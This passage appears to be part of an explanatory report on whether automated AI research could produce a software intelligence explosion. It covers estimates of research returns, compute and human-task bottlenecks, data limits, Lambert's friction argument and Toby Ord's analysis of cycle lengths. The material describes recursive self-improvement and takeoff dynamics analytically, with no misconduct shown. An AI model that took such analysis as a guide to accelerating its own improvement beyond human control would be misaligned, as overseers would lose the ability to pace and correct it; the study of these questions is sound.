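Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, and compared it with earlier estimates of how quickly software in each field had improved. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1, but the other two intervals extended down to 0.73 and 0.38.

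Counting language-model papers misses ideas from other fields. Residual connections, which pass information around a layer of a neural network, came from computer vision and are now standard in language models, but the count doesn't include the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill couldn't simply add every vision paper, because most have nothing to do with language models. Their measure of progress is also crude. It is a single average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up progress.

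Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research effort inside OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff numbers about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, which is roughly its share of the research budget. If efficiency tripled every year, r is 0.96. If it grew sixfold, as the newer estimate has it, r is about 1.6. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore depends on which of the two published estimates of past progress is used.

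Forethought collected estimates of r from a wider range of fields: 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles and 0.8 for computer chess. The chess estimate is the lowest, and Ho and Whitfill consider the data on progress much better there than in other fields because chess programs have ratings from many years of games. But those programs didn't use neural networks, and the estimate may be a poor guide to language models.

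Forethought's best guess is that r is roughly 1 to 4. It raises the measured values to account for improvements they leave out. Improvements made after the main stage of training and better scaffolding might double r, and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Raising the values is reasonable, but the size of the increases is mostly a matter of judgement.

### Cheaper AI researchers and cleverer ones

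Most of these estimates concern the compute needed to train a model, while the size of the workforce depends on the compute needed to run one, which can fall at a different rate. Suppose an improvement lets developers reach the same ability with a model half the size. The smaller model also needs about half as much training text, so training compute falls to a quarter while running compute falls only to half. If all progress were of this kind, the workforce would double only once for every two doublings of training efficiency, and an r based on training efficiency would have to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate.

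Some other improvements, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely, reduce only the compute needed to run the model. In image recognition, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15 months, which suggests that the two kinds of improvement roughly cancelled out. Nobody has shown that the same holds for current language models.

A company could also use more efficient training to build a cleverer model instead of running more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is then worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, but call this assumption potentially questionable. If the cleverer model is worth only 1.5 times as many researchers, r has to exceed 1.7. If it is worth three times as many, an r of 0.63 is enough. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019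 model that struggled to write a coherent page, would probably achieve very little. This suggests that making models cleverer could help much more than running more copies, but it doesn't show how much more when the models are already good researchers.

Growth in compute also complicates estimates of r, because all the historical data come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. Some of the best ideas work well only at large scale. The transformer, for instance, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. An estimate that credits researchers with all of this progress will make r too high for a loop in which the chips stay fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a moderate dependence on compute would cut their estimates to a third, putting them all below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*,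 got opposite results from two versions of their model.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that more analysis of the same historical data won't settle much, and they recommend experiments. A company could give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how many useful ideas each group finds, or test whether improvements that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Researchers could also measure how much past progress came from better training data rather than better algorithms. Some of these experiments would need enough chips to train a leading model, which only a few companies have.

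### Harder ideas in other fields

A natural objection is that research nearly always gets harder. Chan and colleagues cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. It would be surprising if AI were an exception.

Even with an r of 1.5, a fixed staff would make slower and slower progress, and a company would have to double its research effort every year for efficiency to double every eight months. Bloom's finding shows that β is above zero, but the loop can still accelerate as long as λ is larger. Computer chips, for example, have become much harder to improve, but according to Forethought, Davidson estimated that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For graphics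 chips from 2006 to 2022, the figure was about five.

Those figures are probably too high to use for AI labour. They are based on everything companies spent on research, including expensive equipment, and they include savings that came from mass production and factory experience rather than research. But they show that a field can have steeply diminishing returns and still have an r well above 1.

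In a fully automated software loop, every gain in efficiency would enlarge the whole research workforce. Research in most other fields doesn't have this effect. A better variety of wheat doesn't supply more plant breeders, so agriculture has to recruit them from elsewhere. Better chips do help engineers design the next chips, but people still do much of the work. Diminishing returns that slow progress in agriculture could therefore still allow AI progress to accelerate.

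### Too many researchers at once

A more serious problem is that the equation doesn't limit how much work can happen at the same time. With a λ of 0.6, each extra researcher adds less than the last, but the pace of progress still rises without limit. Replacing a few thousand people with a few million equally good AI researchers would increase the workforce about 1,000-fold and the pace of progress 63-fold. Efficiency that had been tripling every year would triple every six days. With the λ of 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' calculation, it would triple about every half hour.

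No research organisation could work like that. Researchers have to wait for the result of one experiment before they can plan the next, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill observe that even an infinite number of Alec Radfords (the researcher who led the work on the first GPT models) couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. Economists developed the model for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. Applying it to a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude in a few years goes far beyond the evidence.

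The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which progress depends on both the number of researchers and the current quality of the software, and neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other. At any given level of quality, progress has a maximum speed, so adding researchers beyond a certain point makes almost no difference. The maximum changes as the software improves. This version is more realistic, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is also harder to estimate. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Trammell on the same subject when they warn that the usual models may fail for very large workforces.

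A limit of this kind would mainly reduce the initial jump. Research could still accelerate later, because better software could make experiments faster or let researchers learn from one experiment what used to take ten. AI researchers may also work together better than people do, because they can share everything they know and a successful team can copy itself. Nobody has measured λ for such a workforce. The weak-to-strong study gives a small reason for doubt, because its nine agents soon converged on a few similar ideas when they weren't given separate starting directions.

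### How much efficiency is left to find

No algorithm can get unlimited ability out of a fixed number of chips, so r must eventually fall to zero. Forethought argues that the limit is probably far above the ability of the first AI systems that can automate research. A human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (thirty years) to become a productive adult, which makes about 10^24 operations. The largest AI training runs used close to 100 times as many when Forethought made the comparison. If the estimate for the brain is roughly right, a method about 100 times as efficient must exist, and there is no reason to think the brain is the best possible design.

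Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the first fully automated research systems. The comparison with the brain directly supports only about two of those orders of magnitude at the training scale it used, though the gap between AI and the brain would widen if developers train with more compute before automating research. The rest depends on how far an ideal algorithm could surpass the brain, which is much harder to judge.

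The loop could stop accelerating long before it reaches the limit, because acceleration ends once r falls below 1. Suppose r starts at 1.5 and falls by the same amount with every tenfold gain in efficiency, reaching zero at the limit. It would then pass 1 when efficiency is a third of the way there, measured in orders of magnitude. The table compares the speed of progress at that point with its speed at the start of full automation.

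| Distance to the limit | Peak pace if λ is 0.6 | Peak pace if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 4 times | 10 times |

The steady decline in r is only an assumption, and returns might stay high until the limit is close. But the earlier results depend heavily on r remaining constant. Progress always becomes ten times as fast eventually with a constant r of 1.5, but if r declines, that happens only if the limit is at the far end of Davidson and Houlden's range and research divides perfectly among any number of workers. Otherwise, a large speed-up would have to come mostly from the initial jump in the size of the workforce, and limits on parallel research would reduce that part of the speed-up the most.

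## Compute and unautomated tasks: the dispute over what could stall the loop

The growth equation for the software-only loop treats researchers' labor as the only input to research. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the number of chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this among the strongest objections to the loop, because extra AI researchers might achieve nothing if they are all waiting for experiments to run. The work could also have to wait for people if AI can't do some part of it.

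### Researchers and chips

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. AI systems then raise its research workforce to 100,000. The larger workforce might make up for the shortage of chips by thinking longer about which experiments to run, designing each one to answer several questions, or testing ideas on tiny models. In that case, researchers and chips are substitutes. But if every idea needs its own full-scale experiment, they are complements, and the company still tests 100 ideas a month.

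Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its compute per employee by σ percent. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much total research effort grows when the workforce expands but compute stays fixed, if both inputs start with equal weight.

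| σ | Workforce 10 times as large | Workforce 1,000 times as large | Unlimited workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.89 | 2.9 times | 16 times | 325 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

Any value below 1 caps research effort. At 0.5, even an infinite workforce only doubles the effort, but at 0.89 the cap is so high that a takeoff could progress far before reaching it.

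### Opposite estimates from the same four companies

To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu add research compute to the growth equation:

dA/dt = δ × A^(1 − β) × F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

A is algorithmic efficiency, K is the compute available for experiments, and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute in research. Labour, L, is the human staff plus however many AI researchers the company's other chips can run. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI part of L but leaves K as it was. Whether growth becomes explosive then depends on σ:

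- If σ is above 1, the condition is the same as without chips: returns to research effort, r, must exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ). With two-thirds of the weight on compute, that means an r above 3.
- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a fixed human staff could then have set off an explosion without any AI.

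They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute in various years from 2014 to 2024, which gave 27 company-years of data. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests the one can replace the other. The estimating equation is

ln(K / H) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

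where H is the number of employees. The result was 2.58, so a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute went with a sixfold increase in compute per employee. On this estimate, chips would not stop the loop.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The number of these that a company can afford is

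E = x × research compute / training compute

If the main training run becomes ten times as large, the same research chips can run only a tenth as many experiments near that size. The factor x represents how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. If experiments a thousandth of the full size are just as informative, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

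The estimates differ because training runs grew so quickly. The price of a unit of compute fell, but the price of an experiment near the size of the largest run rose faster than wages. Over the same period, staff accounted for a shrinking share of costs. If experiments can stay the same size as the main models grow, companies were choosing compute because it was cheaper than staff, and could have hired more people instead. But if experiments have to grow too, companies were paying rising prices for compute that staff couldn't replace.

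The data are too weak to show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The first version is also uncertain, because its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it is below 1, if only by about the margin of error.

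Even the pessimistic version doesn't show that the loop must stall, because it assumes x is constant. If AI researchers learned to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments, they would get more and more useful results from the same chips.

### How much small experiments can tell

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Researchers can already predict some results from very small training runs, and more research might improve the predictions. But as the largest runs grow, researchers may learn less from small experiments about what works.

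The transformer illustrates the difficulty. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, reports that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced in 2017 and 2018, increases with scale. A researcher who compared the two designs at several small sizes might still have seen the gap widening and predicted that it would continue, so improvements of this kind make extrapolation harder but don't rule it out. Extrapolation can also mislead a whole field. Until 2022, developers divided compute between a larger model and more training text using a faulty rule, of a kind that comes from fitting curves to smaller runs.

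In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He published company figures showing that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

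The same report gives examples of models that improved without becoming better at predicting text, which is what they learn in pretraining. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well, but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company can evidently make large gains without larger or better pretraining, though reinforcement learning also uses compute.

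Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a model that takes little compute to train may rely on discoveries from experiments that used far more. The figures for finished models therefore weaken the claim that progress needs ever larger training runs, but they don't show how much progress would continue if the compute for experiments stopped growing.

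Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. This affects calculations that rely on such estimates. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared models' abilities with the compute used to train them and inferred that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If recent models used less compute than Epoch AI assumed, software has been improving faster than this rate. Whitfill and Wu also relied on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

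OpenAI's figures are similarly ambiguous. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's models improved much faster at predicting text in 2026 than before, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless expects that AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. His reasons are that simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years, and that OpenAI's models began answering long-standing mathematical questions in quick succession after one upgrade. The first is a good reason to think that more thought can replace some experiments. The second is weaker, because checking a proof takes little computing power and testing a new way to train a model may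 take a lot.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume, contrary to Pachocki, that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. In their model, time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so slower compute growth means slower time horizon growth, and a software-only singularity is impossible. They point out that both compute and time horizons grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. This fits their model, but two quantities can grow steadily together without one causing the other.

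A fixed stock of chips also has to run the AI researchers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat three uses of compute as separate possible bottlenecks: experiments, running AI researchers, and training. If a company moves chips from experiments to running more researchers, it gets more ideas but has less compute to test them. According to the paper, a loop can also accelerate for a while and then weaken as one of these inputs becomes scarce.

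### The work that stays human

A limit from unautomated tasks doesn't depend on chips, because the work people still do takes as long as before. This is Amdahl's law, which originally described how much faster a program can run when only part of it can be split among processors. The table gives the overall speed-up for a few cases.

| Share of the work AI can do | AI is 10 times as fast as people | 100 times as fast | Instant |
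|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If people still do a tenth of the work, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. AI that works 100 times as fast as people gets most of the way to that limit, so making it faster helps very little. Automating nine-tenths of the remaining human work raises the limit to a hundredfold.

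Moving all the staff to the remaining tasks doesn't raise this limit. If those tasks are a tenth of the work on each project, the staff can still complete only ten times as many projects. A company could raise the limit somewhat by hiring more people, or by having them review fewer results and accepting more mistakes.

Making AI researchers more efficient therefore has a different effect from making them more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both letting the same chips supply more AI labour and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. When human work is the bottleneck, only shrinking that share helps much.

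The value of r determines how fast the human share must shrink. At an r of 1.5, research effort must rise about 1.6-fold with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress at a constant pace, because ideas get harder to find. If tasks have to be done in fixed proportions and people are the scarce input, effort can rise that much only if the human share falls by about 37%. Progress accelerates if the share falls by more than this with every doubling and slows if it falls by less, so the rate of decline matters more than the share that remains at any one time.

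*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is the main reply to the bottleneck argument. It models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes the others more productive, as better chips do for software. Greater economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as tasks were automated fast enough.

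The reply addresses both limits, because automation keeps reducing the human share and hardware research lets the supply of compute grow. But relying on hardware gives up the software-only loop, whose main attraction was speed. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware typically depends on years of manufacturing and construction. The reply also requires automation to be fast enough, which the two sides dispute. Chan and colleagues say nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow research. The paper makes a good case that bottlenecks need not be permanent, but it doesn't establish whether they would last for months or decades.

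### When the training data run out

Better algorithms might also lack enough training data. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Human experts write worked examples for models to imitate, but they may struggle to do so for models that are better than they are.

Developers have partly got around the shortage of data in mathematics and programming by using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same method suits AI research when an agent can change some code, train a small model and see whether the model improved. It is slower in a field such as biology, where checking an answer may take an expensive laboratory experiment with an unclear result. A shortage of data may therefore be less of an obstacle to AI systems improving at AI research than to those improvements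 spreading to other fields.

Algorithmic progress can also reduce the need for data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of this progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning it lets a model learn more from the same text. If that continues, improvements that save compute would also stretch the supply of data.

### Lambert's case for friction

Economic models reduce research to a few inputs. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 Interconnects essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues instead from the experience of building language models. He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development and expected a year or more of rapid progress from it, but he thinks friction will make the long-run trend look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

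One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. An agent that improves a model's mathematics score may make its writing worse, and someone has to notice and decide whether the trade is worth it. Lambert also points to AutoML, a set of methods for automatically choosing a model's design and settings, which never changed AI researchers' work in the way enthusiasts expected.

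Another obstacle is the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher benefits a lot from having three or four agents. Some people can find useful work for 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. AI managers could assign the tasks instead, but Lambert expects them to have the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions, as some agents did in the weak-to-strong study.

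The third is that people decide who gets the chips. A large company can easily approve letting agents spend less than a million dollars a day on small improvements, but Lambert doubts it would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of compute to run research from beginning to end. Lambert doesn't consider this a large friction at present. It also depends on company policy, which could change quickly if agents proved reliable or a competitor took the risk first.

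Lambert expects AI to automate engineering and then basic model research, but sees no simple route from there to discoveries on the scale of reasoning models. This plausibly explains why agents that do well on narrow problems don't yet replace researchers, and it matches their poor results on open-ended questions. It is much less convincing as a forecast of linear progress, because Lambert doesn't measure any of these frictions, and constant friction would only slow an accelerating process. Friction would have to grow as the models improve to stop the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in its November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the published report.

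## Toby Ord's analysis: how the length of each cycle limits the speed

Even if chips were plentiful and AI did all the work, each cycle would take time. A better training method speeds up research only after a company has trained a model with it, tested the model and put it to work. The growth equation for the software-only loop leaves out this delay, so in the equation a 1% rise in efficiency immediately makes the AI workforce 1% larger.

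In August 2026, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, added the delay from each cycle back into the mathematics. He showed that if a cycle can't get shorter than some minimum, growth never reaches infinity, however large the gain from each cycle, though it can still be extremely fast.

### Three kinds of growth

Ord distinguishes three kinds of growth in a quantity A, such as algorithmic efficiency. A simple equation can represent each:

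- Exponential growth: dA/dt = A. The quantity grows by the same percentage every year.
- Faster than exponential, but never infinite: dA/dt = A × (1 + ln A). The percentage keeps rising, but A is finite at every date.
- Singular growth: dA/dt = A². The quantity reaches infinity on a definite date.

In the table, all three start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate.

| Years | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 2 | 3 |
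|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| Faster than exponential | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 595 | 190 million |
| Singular | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite since year 1 | infinite since year 1 |

The roboticist Hans Moravec explored the borders between these cases. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) imagined computers producing the knowledge that makes computers faster. If their total computing power grew in proportion to knowledge, progress was exponential, but if it grew with the square of knowledge, progress reached infinity in a finite time. Moravec later found that any power of A above 1 also leads to infinity in a finite time. With an exponent of 1.01 instead of 2, the singularity in the table would come after 100 years instead of one. The middle equation also comes from Moravec, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological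 Singularity* (Moravec, 2003).

Economic models of the software-only loop use a power of A, so in those models all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord points out that this follows from the choice of equation. Growth could be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity if, for example, each AI researcher became slightly more productive in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. In continuous equations, though, this middle case occupies a very narrow range, and a small change in the returns to research would move growth out of it.

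### Counting the turns

Continuous equations work well when feedback is quick. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, and there is no need to model each step separately. In AI research, however, a step may take months or years.

Ord therefore counts turns and records how long each one takes. Let T₁ be the length of the first turn, which is its generation time, and ΔA₁ the increase in A that it produces. T₂ and ΔA₂ are the same quantities for the next turn, and so on. Ord's singularity theorem says that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if both of these hold:

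T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Infinitely many cycles have to fit into a finite time, and their total gain has to be infinite.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many turns can finish before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, A is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can never exceed its starting value plus that total. So A can grow past every finite level by a definite date only if the generation times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. When both conditions hold, infinitely many turns finish by a definite date, and their gains take A past every finite level before then.

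If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, a singularity is impossible because infinitely many cycles would take forever. For example, if A grows continuously at a rate of A², it reaches infinity in a finite time. If A² is instead added once per fixed-length cycle, A never reaches infinity in a finite time, though it still grows much faster than exponentially. Ord concludes that faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, a narrow exception in the continuous equations, is the normal outcome when A grows explosively but cycles can't become arbitrarily short.

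Generation time is different from doubling time. If every cycle takes three months but each brings a larger percentage gain than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it will reach infinity in a finite time.

The theorem also doesn't rank loops by speed, as two of Ord's examples show. In both, A starts at 1. Suppose first that the nth turn of a loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. A is 2,048 after three turns and has 620 digits after the fourth, just over two years in. But this loop has no singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Now suppose the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100 years, so A reaches infinity by then, but it only about triples in the first two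 years. People living through a takeoff would care far more about growth in those two years than about whether A eventually reaches infinity.

### Solomonoff's doublings with a floor

Generation times shrink on their own if AI researchers improve the speed of the chips they run on. Ord illustrates this with a simple model based on the work of Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to make chips faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. The total is

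2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

so infinitely many doublings finish by year 4.

Solomonoff's original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was more gradual. It assumed that computing costs halved every four years while people did the research, and fell faster as the combined number of human and artificial computer scientists grew. If each year's spending could buy, at starting prices, machines equal to a tenth of the human computer science community, the model reached infinity in about 11 years. With ten times the spending, it took about four and a half years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid, and predicted only that the community's capacity would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years.

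With a minimum generation time, chip speed no longer becomes infinite at year 4, as it does in the simple model. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, the time a factory might need to switch to a new chip. The first four doublings still finish after three years and nine months, and the fifth finishes at year 4, when chips are 32 times as fast as at the start. Speed then doubles four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase, reaching 512 times its starting level by year 5 and about 8,000 times by year 6.

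If these were doublings of algorithmic efficiency, 16-fold annual growth would be less dramatic than it sounds, because efficiency has already been growing threefold a year by the older estimate and sixfold by the newer one. Measured in doublings, 16-fold growth is about 2.5 times the older pace and 1.5 times the newer one. For an intelligence explosion with three-month turns, each generation would have to be much more than twice as efficient as the last. The table shows how large the gain per turn must be to fit ten years of progress, at the older pace, into one year.

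| Length of a turn | 1 year | 3 months | 1 month | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain needed from each turn | 59,000-fold | 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.2-fold |

A 16-fold gain in one generation seems implausible today, but a loop might work up to it because each generation supplies a larger workforce. The growth equation for the software-only loop gives an idea of how long that would take. As in an earlier example, λ is assumed to be 0.6, β is 0.4 and efficiency starts out tripling every year. In the three-month version below, the workforce grows only when the next generation is ready.

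| Total gain in efficiency by | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant feedback | 3.5 times | 18 times | 220 times | 38,000 times | infinite since year 4.6 |
| Three-month turns | 3.1 times | 13 times | 86 times | 1,500 times | 240,000 times |

By year 4, the delay has left AI behind by a factor of about 26. Progress still reaches ten times its starting speed after about five and a half years, compared with 4.1 years under instant feedback. On these assumptions, a fixed three-month turn postpones the acceleration by a little over a year and prevents the singularity but not a rapid takeoff. The calculation relies on returns staying high, and on a company finding useful work for a hugely expanded workforce within each turn.

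### How short a turn could get

Training is probably the slowest step for AI companies. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, and that nobody has direct evidence on how much steps like this would slow a self-improvement loop.

In July 2025, Epoch AI reported that training times for leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected them to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. In a simple model of this trade-off, the best length for a run is one divided by the combined growth rate of chips and algorithms. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which are growth rates of 1.1 and 0.3 on a logarithmic scale. These add up to 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

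The same rule implies that a fast loop would shorten training runs. If algorithms improved ten times as quickly, the best length would be about a month, since the methods used in a nine-month run would be badly out of date by the end. The length of recent runs therefore reflects the current rate of progress more than a technical minimum. But a shorter run on the same chips does less total computation, so the company gives up some capability to get the next model sooner.

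Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, efficiency has to double about five times before research becomes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company also has to halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Progress then becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally much greater if progress would otherwise become twice as fast after one doubling, because two are then needed.

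If one doubling in six always went into shorter training, a 90-day run would shrink to nine days by the time efficiency had improved a millionfold, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range of possible improvement. At the high end, 16 orders of magnitude, the run would take about five hours. This supports Ord's claim that generation times won't reach zero, but they could still fall a long way if training can be spread across the chips efficiently enough.

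A sudden start would make retraining a bigger obstacle. In another Forethought model, AI takes over research while training runs still last 100 days, and efficiency initially doubles about every month. With typical settings, the model reaches infinity in 5 months without retraining and in 16 months with it. If runs have already shortened to 30 days, that falls to 10 months. Forethought calls this rough work. The model reaches infinity only because it lets the effective training time shrink without limit, which Ord considers highly unlikely. Still, the comparison suggests that long training runs could stretch a takeoff from a few months to a year or more.

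A company can also improve its AI researchers without training a new model from scratch. It can give the existing model more reinforcement learning, write better scaffolding, or reduce the compute each copy needs so that the same chips can run more copies. Forethought left these improvements out of its modelling and says they could allow a very fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues agree that developers could keep improving one model this way, but say it is unclear how much the model would improve.

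Ord doubts that the quickest routes would go far by themselves. An agent could rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but it would still be using the same model, and the gains would probably run out soon. The disappointing results of the scaffolds that followed AutoGPT are consistent with this. Further training looks more promising. If weeks of reinforcement learning can repeatedly bring gains like the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the relevant generation time could be weeks, even while pretraining takes months.

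Release dates don't reliably show which route a company is using. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, but companies can work on several models at once, so models can come out two months apart even if each takes much longer to build. A loop speeds up through feedback only when researchers use one model to build the next, so the relevant interval runs from one model starting work to a successor that benefited from that work.

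More chips don't necessarily shorten that interval. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that training runs and experiments include calculations that must wait for earlier ones to finish. Extra chips allow more experiments to run at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, reduces the time each sequence of calculations takes. If that technology improves as quickly as the research workforce grows, the usual models of an explosion still apply. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen, but later. If it improves only enough to support exponential growth, automation raises the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

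### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord expects something like this last case. As AI takes over research, generation times fall towards machine speed and progress accelerates. Once generation times reach a minimum, growth continues at a much higher but steady exponential rate, and eventually levels off. This path assumes that each turn improves A by about the same percentage, which Ord finds plausible but has no measurements to support. If the percentage keeps rising, the result is very different, as the three-month version of the growth equation shows.

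Without strong assumptions about the equation governing growth, no finite run of data can prove or exclude a singularity. For example, if a capability measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, economic models might predict a singularity, but the same figures also fit A = e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which never becomes infinite. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These reports would at least show whether cycles are getting shorter and how close they might be to a minimum length.

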